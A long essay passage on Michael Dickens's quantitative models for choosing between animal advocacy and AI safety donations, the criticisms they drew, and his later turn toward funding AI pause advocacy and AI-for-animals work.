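The cage-free score assumes that a day of a caged hen's suffering is a third as bad as a day of human suffering. With the prior median at 1, Dickens had to lower that to one ten-thousandth before the campaigns scored slightly below malaria nets (6.5 versus 7.5). Nets could also score higher if a donor combined several less favorable assumptions about the campaigns. With a prior median of 0.1 and a hen's suffering weighted at one-hundredth of a human's, the campaigns scored 14. That fell to 3.6, below the nets' 4.4, if the campaigns were also assumed to have brought the change forward by 3 to 10 years instead of 5 to 10, and to have spared as few as 50 million hens from cages instead of at least 100 million.

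### Why AI safety fell behind

Like the 2015 essays, an early version of the model put AI safety first. It could not combine good and bad effects, so it counted only the good futures that preventing extinction would make possible. It also left out the chance that concern for animals would make people more accepting of unfamiliar minds, and so more likely to create an extremely good future. Dickens did not think this particularly likely, but such a future would be so good that even a small chance made a big difference. After he fixed both problems, animal advocacy came out ahead.

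AI safety's naive estimate was still about 100 times higher, but AI safety scored lower because its estimate was less certain. In the published scores, lowering the prior median from 100 to 1 cut the AI safety score from about 10,000 to 119, a factor of 84. Since 84 is about 100^0.96, the prior had roughly 96 percent of the weight and the estimate 4 percent. At that weight, a hundredfold lead in the naive estimate raises the score by only about 20 percent.

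A small difference in spread can outweigh a hundredfold difference between estimates. With a prior of median 1 and spread 0.5, an invented estimate of 10^47 with a spread of 2.5 scores 121, while an invented estimate of 10^45 with a spread of 2.25 scores 247. These scores are close to the published 119 and 240. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a guess about the far future has a spread of 2.25 or 2.5.

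For the same reason, the estimated danger from AI hardly affected the ranking. If Dickens had been certain that AI would cause extinction unless somebody prevented it, p would have risen from 10 to 100 percent. With the same spread, that would have raised the AI safety score by about 10 percent, to little more than half the animal advocacy score.

### What would reverse the order

Dickens thought the factor of two was fairly easy to overturn. AI safety scores about three times as high as The Humane League if animal advocacy does nothing to make hedonium more likely, and about twice as high if hedonium is not a good outcome. Greater doubt about whether today's advocacy changes values in the far future could also put AI safety ahead. Dickens thought that much doubt was defensible and suspected he was still too optimistic about this effect.

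The first of these changes shifts the ratio between the two causes about sixfold. Since a hundredfold change in an estimate moves the model's score by a fifth, this suggests that nearly all the far-future value of advocacy came through hedonium. The model therefore ranked leaflets about chickens above AI research largely because they might, very indirectly, make people more willing to fill the universe with tiny happy minds. The chickens' own suffering hardly affected the ranking for the same reason. Advocacy stayed ahead even when Dickens made their suffering 100 times less important than a human's and discounted other animals and insects even more.

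Two other changes favored AI safety, though Dickens thought both were too large. One raised the spread of the prior from 0.5 to 3. The other cut the spread of the estimate of how much work would prevent unfriendly AI from 1.7 to about 1, which would narrow its 80 percent range from a factor of 23,000 to a factor of about 370. Lowering that estimate without reducing its uncertainty would make little difference.

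### Disputes over the inputs

Shulman's most damaging criticism was that the spreadsheet valued hedonium too low relative to insects. It assigned 0.04 to an insect and 1,000 to a human brain's worth of hedonium. But a human brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons, while a honeybee has nearly a million and most insects have far fewer. By neuron count alone, the resources for one human brain could support about a million insects. At 0.04 each, they would be worth 40,000, or 40 times as much as the hedonium, even though hedonium is by definition the best possible use of those resources. Dickens agreed that this was "pretty clearly a mistake."

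Shulman also doubted that people would be a fifth as likely to create the worst possible universe as the best one, since hardly anyone would want the worst one. Dickens cut the ratio to one-fiftieth, but he still thought a malevolent AI might produce dolorium, either because someone accidentally reversed the sign of its goals or because someone built it for conquest.

Shulman raised a different objection to the 40 percent for biological life. Dickens answered that nobody could be more than about 90 percent sure what people will be made of in a thousand years. Shulman replied that he was not predicting the end of biology. He was objecting that the spreadsheet included galaxies full of only biological life or only machine minds, but none with both. If biological settlers used even a tiny fraction of the spare energy to run computers, he argued, machine minds would outnumber them. Dickens conceded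 this too.

Shulman also made criticisms that bore more directly on animal advocacy. He said that one input implied past spending on online ads had already created millions of vegetarians, which was obviously false. He also asked why greater concern for small minds should make dolorium less likely, since someone trying to make the universe as bad as possible could do it more efficiently if they knew that small minds can suffer. This objection mattered because the advocacy score depended heavily on dolorium scenarios.

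For AI-targeted values spreading, the spreadsheet assumed that AI developers who cared about animals would certainly prevent factory farming. Shulman asked why the developers would have that power rather than governments, their employers or the public. Dickens answered that the model already weighted the benefit by the chance that factory farming would exist. This does not explain why the developers would get to decide.

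Dickens accepted most of Shulman's points and promised to change the spreadsheet, but the scores in the post and the June correction both come from the original inputs.

Buck Shlegeris, who later ran the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought the survey-based estimate of the chance of extinction was too low. He compared relying on the survey to estimating the probability that chickens matter morally by counting vegetarians. Dickens agreed that the people surveyed were too optimistic, and he had meant to enter a more pessimistic figure. Shlegeris also thought the estimate of the field's size was far too high, since there were perhaps 50 AI safety researchers at the time and the range started at 200. Dickens answered that he would be surprised if there were fewer than 200 within 20 years, and that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive before then. The field passed 200 in well under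 10 years and had several hundred technical researchers by 2025.

Another commenter pointed out that the model assumed civilizations that had already spread through space could not go extinct. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, which the commenter took from existing estimates, humanity would last an average of 10,000 more years instead of billions. Dickens expected the yearly risk to fall as people settled more planets, so that extinction might be about as likely between years 100 and 1,000 as between years 1,000 and 10,000. The commenter calculated that, over 10^11 years, the future would keep about 30 percent of its value if each tenfold stretch of time carried a 10 percent risk, and about 0.07 percent if each carried a 50 percent risk.

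Dickens pointed out that, in his model, even large changes of this kind barely affect a score and tend to affect all far-future work together. Because the estimate gets 4 percent of the weight, losing all but 0.07 percent of the future's value would lower a score by only about a quarter.

A commenter also questioned whether the first dollars spent on reducing extinction risk do as much good as later ones. If the yearly risk is constant, cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 percent adds 500 years to humanity's expected future, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0.05 percent adds 1,000. Solving a small part of the problem could then be worth less than a proportional share of the value of solving all of it. The commenter found these steeply rising returns odd and was open to other models.

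### How Dickens used the scores

*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* drew praise, and one reader offered to help add alternate foods for agricultural catastrophes to the model as another cause. An effective altruism reference site's entry, *a bayesian model for focus area selection*, summarized the conclusion as vegan advocacy having the largest effects both directly and on the long-term future, but left out how close AI safety was. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, moved further toward donating to long-term causes in 2022 because he had concluded from the model that long-term effects dominate.

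Dickens followed the ranking when choosing a cause. In November, he wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2016* (Dickens, 2016) that he planned to give $20,000 to the Good Food Institute, which supports companies and research developing alternatives to animal products. He still considered AI safety the most important catastrophic risk to work on, and would probably have chosen MIRI for a donation in that area. He could also think of plenty of good reasons to put existential risk first.

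The choice of charity exposed a problem with the model. The Good Food Institute scored higher than vegetarian outreach on direct effects but lower on far-future effects, despite the model's assumption that whatever reduced suffering now would also reduce it later. The estimate for the institute was larger but less certain, and uncertainty lowered the far-future score more than the direct one. Dickens saw that this made no sense and trusted the direct score over the far-future score. But the case for animal advocacy over AI safety also rested on comparing far-future scores.

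Shulman found a related fault in a later version of the model, a web app. The app assumed that between 500 million and 2 billion people would switch to cultured meat if it were available. Raising the upper figure to 6 billion should help a charity that promotes cultured meat, but it lowered the Good Food Institute's direct score from 9,375 to 1,855 because the wider range made the estimate less certain. Dickens thought a wider range should usually lower a score, though perhaps not by so much. He still believed the direct scores were closer to the truth than the raw estimates, but said he had "no idea about the far-future posteriors."

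## Why Dickens put AI risk first from 2024

After 2016, Dickens gave for a while to groups whose work seemed likely to help animals over the long run, such as the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to care about more kinds of beings. He later supported the Global Priorities Institute, an academic center for research on how to do the most good, because he wanted its staff to think about cause prioritization so that he would not have to. He mentioned these gifts, without dates or amounts, in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). He also wrote there that he had never donated directly to reducing existential risk, which he began doing that year.

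| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Good Food Institute | $20,000 planned |
| Later | Sentience Institute, then Global Priorities Institute | not stated |
| 2024 | PauseAI US | $30,000 planned |
| 2024 | AI Safety and Governance Fund | $5,000 planned, $10,000 given |
| 2024 | PauseAI Global | $5,000 given |
| 2025 | PauseAI US | $40,000 planned |

After giving to PauseAI Global, Dickens decided to investigate properly and spent an hour or two on each of 28 organizations. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests which messages about AI risk persuade people, came first, but it was small and he did not want to supply too much of its budget. PauseAI US, which organizes protests and lobbies Congress for a pause in AI development, came second. MIRI, a finalist in 2015, came fifth.

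### The case Dickens made in 2024

Dickens still thought that long-term work for animals was important, and he was 99 percent sure that it was far more neglected than existential risk. But he reasoned that if people build a friendly AI, animals and other non-human minds will probably be fine too. He was 75 percent confident that an extra dollar would do more good in existential risk than in long-term animal work if both had the same funding, and 65 percent confident that it would at actual funding levels.

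He was more confident that AI was the largest existential risk. He gave a 95 percent chance that engineered pandemics were considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction, and an 85 percent chance that nuclear war was a smaller extinction risk than AI. In 2015, he had instead said that biosecurity was probably a bigger risk than AI.

Dickens ranked global priorities research below AI risk because he thought there was too little time for it. Fully aligning an AI, meaning getting it to pursue the right goals, may require answers to basic questions in ethics, and he thought there was almost no chance of finding them before human-level AI arrived. A mostly friendly AI might leave people time to work out the rest.

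Dickens was nearly as pessimistic about alignment research. For about a decade he had weakly believed that the field was not on pace, but hoped it would grow as the danger became more obvious. By 2024 he had given up that hope, and he put a 70 percent probability on the field needing a fundamentally new approach. He also thought less time was available. In 2016 he had considered human-level AI unlikely within 20 years. In 2024 he called transformative AI, which would radically change society, unlikely within five years but not unthinkable.

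Dickens had once thought policy even less promising than research. He changed his mind partly because of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. He also used to trust people with good social skills over his own judgment about how the public would react to talk of extinction, but polls showed that the public accepted it much more readily than those people had predicted. In one AI Policy Institute poll, 56 percent of voters said it would be good to slow AI progress significantly, and 27 percent disagreed. Dickens put an 80 percent probability on policy being more promising than research.

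### Emotion and argument

Dickens says he had long held most of these beliefs. He had accepted the case for existential risk for years but let an emotional distaste for the cause override it. Animals suffer on such a scale today that working on anything else felt irresponsible to him, and people who talked about human extinction seemed to forget every other species.

This fits 2015 well. Dickens ranked preventing extinction first, felt uncomfortable about MIRI, and chose a fundraiser that served both causes. It fits 2016 less well, because the model put animal advocacy ahead of AI safety by a factor of two, so a gift to an animal charity was consistent with its results, however shaky they were. Dickens also had a non-emotional reason to hold back from AI safety. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he recalled hesitating from about 2015 to 2020 because an AI aligned with human wishes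 might be bad for animals.

In a footnote to the 2024 post, Dickens acknowledged that one relevant belief had changed, as he now thought policy advocacy had a reasonable chance of working. This change matters a great deal because he had written off alignment research, so if he had still thought policy was hopeless, he would have had little in AI safety to fund. In another footnote, he raised the opposite worry, that he might now be giving AI too much weight because he was afraid of being killed by it, and asked how he would know. Distaste may well explain why he avoided the question for so long, but the answer he reached in 2024 depended on his newer belief about policy.

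### When a donation to research matters

Midway through writing the 2024 post, Dickens realized that he had made a major decision without quantifying it, which was unusual for him. He then built a rough model to compare alignment research with policy. He said that if the model had contradicted his beliefs, he would have changed the model, and that he would have changed his beliefs only if no reasonable version of the model fitted them.

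In the model, a donation to alignment research matters only if it pushes total spending past the unknown cost of solving alignment, much as a vote matters only if it breaks a tie. Dickens's median guesses were that the world would spend $1 billion and that solving alignment would cost $100 billion. If he had been certain of both, a donation would have been worthless. But he was very unsure of both, so there was some chance that the two amounts would turn out to be close.

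Some invented spreads show how much this matters. If spending and cost are independent and log-normal, with those medians and a spread of one order of magnitude each, the gap between their logarithms averages 2, with a spread of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Spending exceeds cost only if the gap falls below zero, which is 2 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations below its average. The last column gives the chance that a donor who raises total spending by 0.1 percent, or $1 million at the median, pushes it above the cost.

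| Spread of each quantity, in orders of magnitude | Chance that spending exceeds cost | Chance that 0.1 percent more spending tips the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1 in 220,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 18 billion |

Here, wide uncertainty makes research look better, whereas in 2016 it made AI safety look worse because the prior discounted uncertain estimates more heavily. The two effects are compatible, since the first depends on how often spending might meet the cost of alignment and the second on how far to trust an estimate. A donor who used both methods and widened the range for that cost would get a larger estimate but also a heavier discount.

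With Dickens's inputs, policy was about 3 times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised that ratio to over 1,000. Research was more cost-effective if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help.

The higher figure is hard to reconstruct. Dickens set the default cost range at $1 billion to $1 trillion and described these as the 25th and 75th percentiles. He wrote that raising the low end to $10 billion made extra research spending worth almost nothing. With spending fixed at $1 billion, that change should reduce the value of extra research spending by only about a quarter. If the two ends of the range were really the 5th and 95th percentiles, the value would fall nearly fortyfold. The ratio between policy and research therefore depends heavily on how likely Dickens thought the extreme cases were.

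### Disputes over a pause

Dickens most wanted governments to enforce a pause or slowdown in AI development. He thought the best argument against this was that China or a careless company would get ahead. He answered that China was behind and seemed less interested in racing, that treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, and that it does not matter who builds a superintelligence first if nobody can control it.

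Delay also leaves slightly less of the universe within reach. Dickens assumed that the reachable part would stay usable for another billion years and that its volume grows with the cube of the time available. After a delay of 100 years, (1 − 10^-7)³ of it is left, or 99.99997 percent. By this estimate, a century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 3 in 10 million. The calculation gives no special weight to people alive now, who might die waiting for the medicine AI could bring. Dickens thought this concern would be decisive only for someone who considered the risk tiny or cared very little about future generations, but he said he should change sides if he was wrong about how much delay would lose.

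Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to Dickens's preference for working against AI companies. Dickens had listed cases in which people who cared about safety failed to change OpenAI from inside. Alexander thought the list was one-sided, since many good things have happened because someone, such as Abraham Lincoln, first gained power within a system. He suspected the outcome would depend on how much alignment work the companies did during the fastest stretch of AI progress. He thought five more bills like SB 1047 might not be worth having if executives came to see alignment as their enemies' cause. He was most hopeful about preparing now for a pause campaign during that stretch.

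Dickens replied that this had made him more uncertain, but he thought Alexander's argument required alignment to be basically easy, progress to be gradual, and company leaders to be open to persuasion. Alexander accepted that he was assuming gradual progress, but said the key question was whether thousands of copies of an advanced AI could make headway on alignment. Dickens did not expect protests to work either, and said he was picking "whichever bad plan seems the least bad."

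Mikhail Samin, who runs the fund Dickens ranked first, thought PauseAI US would probably do more harm than good because its actions might backfire. The following April, Dickens looked into the evidence on protests and became fairly confident that peaceful ones help. But the good studies covered nationwide protests, and PauseAI's were small. He thought most of their value came from the small chance that they would grow a lot.

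### The position in 2025

By November 2025, Dickens wanted a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone proved it safe. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent and thought that if humanity survived, it would be through luck. He did not expect a pause campaign, milder regulation, or alignment research to succeed. He preferred a pause campaign mainly because he thought the alternatives were worse than people believed, and he admitted he had no strong argument for this.

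*AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, which Dickens wrote for Rethink Priorities in September 2025, makes a fuller case for advocacy. Ideally, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years agreeing on how to govern AI, and campaigners would then push for that. But the executive summary puts the chance of transformative AI within 5 to 10 years at 25 to 75 percent, based on forecasts, so the agreement could easily come too late. AI governance also already had three times as many researchers as advocates, according to Jason Green-Lowe's estimate from LinkedIn data.

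Dickens kept PauseAI US as his main recipient because he knew of no other group running letter-writing campaigns to Congress, and the only other American group organizing protests, Stop AI, used disruptive tactics that he doubted would work. PauseAI US also had no support from institutional grantmakers.

### AI that is good for humans and bad for animals

In 2024 Dickens had paid little attention to AI-for-animals, the work of making sure advanced AI is good for non-humans as well as humans. He first declined to cover it when Rethink Priorities asked him to, then changed his mind because of a simple argument. Suppose an AI aligned with human wishes has an 80 percent chance of being good for animals, leaving a 20 percent chance of a bad outcome. If AI-for-animals gets 5 percent as much money as AI safety, and the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the money already in a field,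 then a dollar does 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 times as much good in AI-for-animals as in AI safety. The executive summary put the actual share below 5 percent, which would make the ratio higher.

The calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that AI is certain to be misaligned unless someone prevents it, and the 20 percent applies only if someone aligns it. It also assumes that the two problems are equally hard and the bad outcomes equally bad.

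Dickens still gave only to AI risk advocacy in 2025. The advocacy projects he liked were also very short of money, perhaps more so than AI-for-animals. A successful AI pause would give people more time to work on AI-for-animals, so the same donation could help both causes.

In March 2026 Dickens modeled the choice in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (2026). He assumed that making an aligned AI good for animals would cost 3 to 30 times less than solving alignment, and that each dollar would attract 1 to 10 times as much work to this new field. The animal work matters only if someone solves alignment (12 percent) and the resulting AI would not be good for animals anyway (30 percent). Treating both ranges as log-normal and using their averages gives

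12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

which matches the published result: a dollar buys 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on alignment. For animal welfare alone, the ratio was 2.7, with a 90 percent range of 0.34 to 7.9.

Small changes can reverse the order. If the animal work attracts no further effort, general alignment work is 1.5 times better even for animals. Dickens also wrote that his own hunch for the chance of solving alignment was closer to 20 percent. Using that instead of 12 percent moves the result the other way, raising the 2.7 figure to about 4.5.

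He thought the largest uncertainty was how bad an animal-unfriendly future would be. He assumed it would be only 1 to 10 percent as bad as the good future is good, but thought someone could reasonably put the figure at 100 times or more. A figure above 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times would make solving alignment bad for animals on average, because a misaligned AI is neither good nor bad for them in the model.

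Before building the model, Dickens had thought that the animal work might be more important than campaigning for a pause. Afterward he put the pause first, because he already believed that a pause campaign was better than alignment research, and the animal work no longer looked dramatically better than alignment research. The pause's lead over the animal work is small if the 2024 figure is used, since policy came out 3 times better than research in that model, and the animal work came out 2.7 times better than alignment research for animals in this one. Counting the benefits of alignment to humans would widen the lead.

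### The chance that aligned AI is good for animals

The model was one of seven posts that Dickens wrote for the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), on the claim that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. The day after posting the model, he gave rough credences for the future in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026).

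| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI kills everyone | 40% |
| Alignment turns out to be fairly easy | 15% |
| Superintelligence takes much longer than expected | 15% |
| Humanity decides not to build it | 15% |
| Nothing so dramatic happens, perhaps because Dickens's whole framework is wrong | 15% |

A decade earlier, Dickens had expected a solution to alignment to work out what people would value if they thought more carefully, and he was fairly confident that this would include the welfare of animals. Companies were instead training AI on something closer to a list of virtues. He gave that approach, if it works at all, a 50 percent chance of being good for animals, and a deeper solution 80 percent. He thought people could find a deeper solution only if they had more time, which covers the two outcomes in which superintelligence comes late or humanity holds off. The overall chance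 that an aligned AI is good for animals is then

(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) ÷ 0.45 = 0.70.

In the same debate, Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, looked mainly at wild animals and put the chance at about 30 percent. That estimate would raise the 2.7 in Dickens's model to about 16, because the animal work would matter more often and general alignment work would help animals less. For a donor who cared mainly about animals, a pause campaign that was only 3 times as good as alignment research would then be worth much less than the animal work.

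Dickens was more worried about extinction than about the fate of animals under an aligned AI. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose...* (2026), he argued that the risk of extinction could not be below 25 percent on the current path. One reason, according to an abstract of the post, was that AI developers invest about 100 times as much in making AI more capable as in aligning it. In the last of the debate posts, *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026), he told animal advocates not to plan for a world in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming continues, because he saw no plausible way for both to happen.
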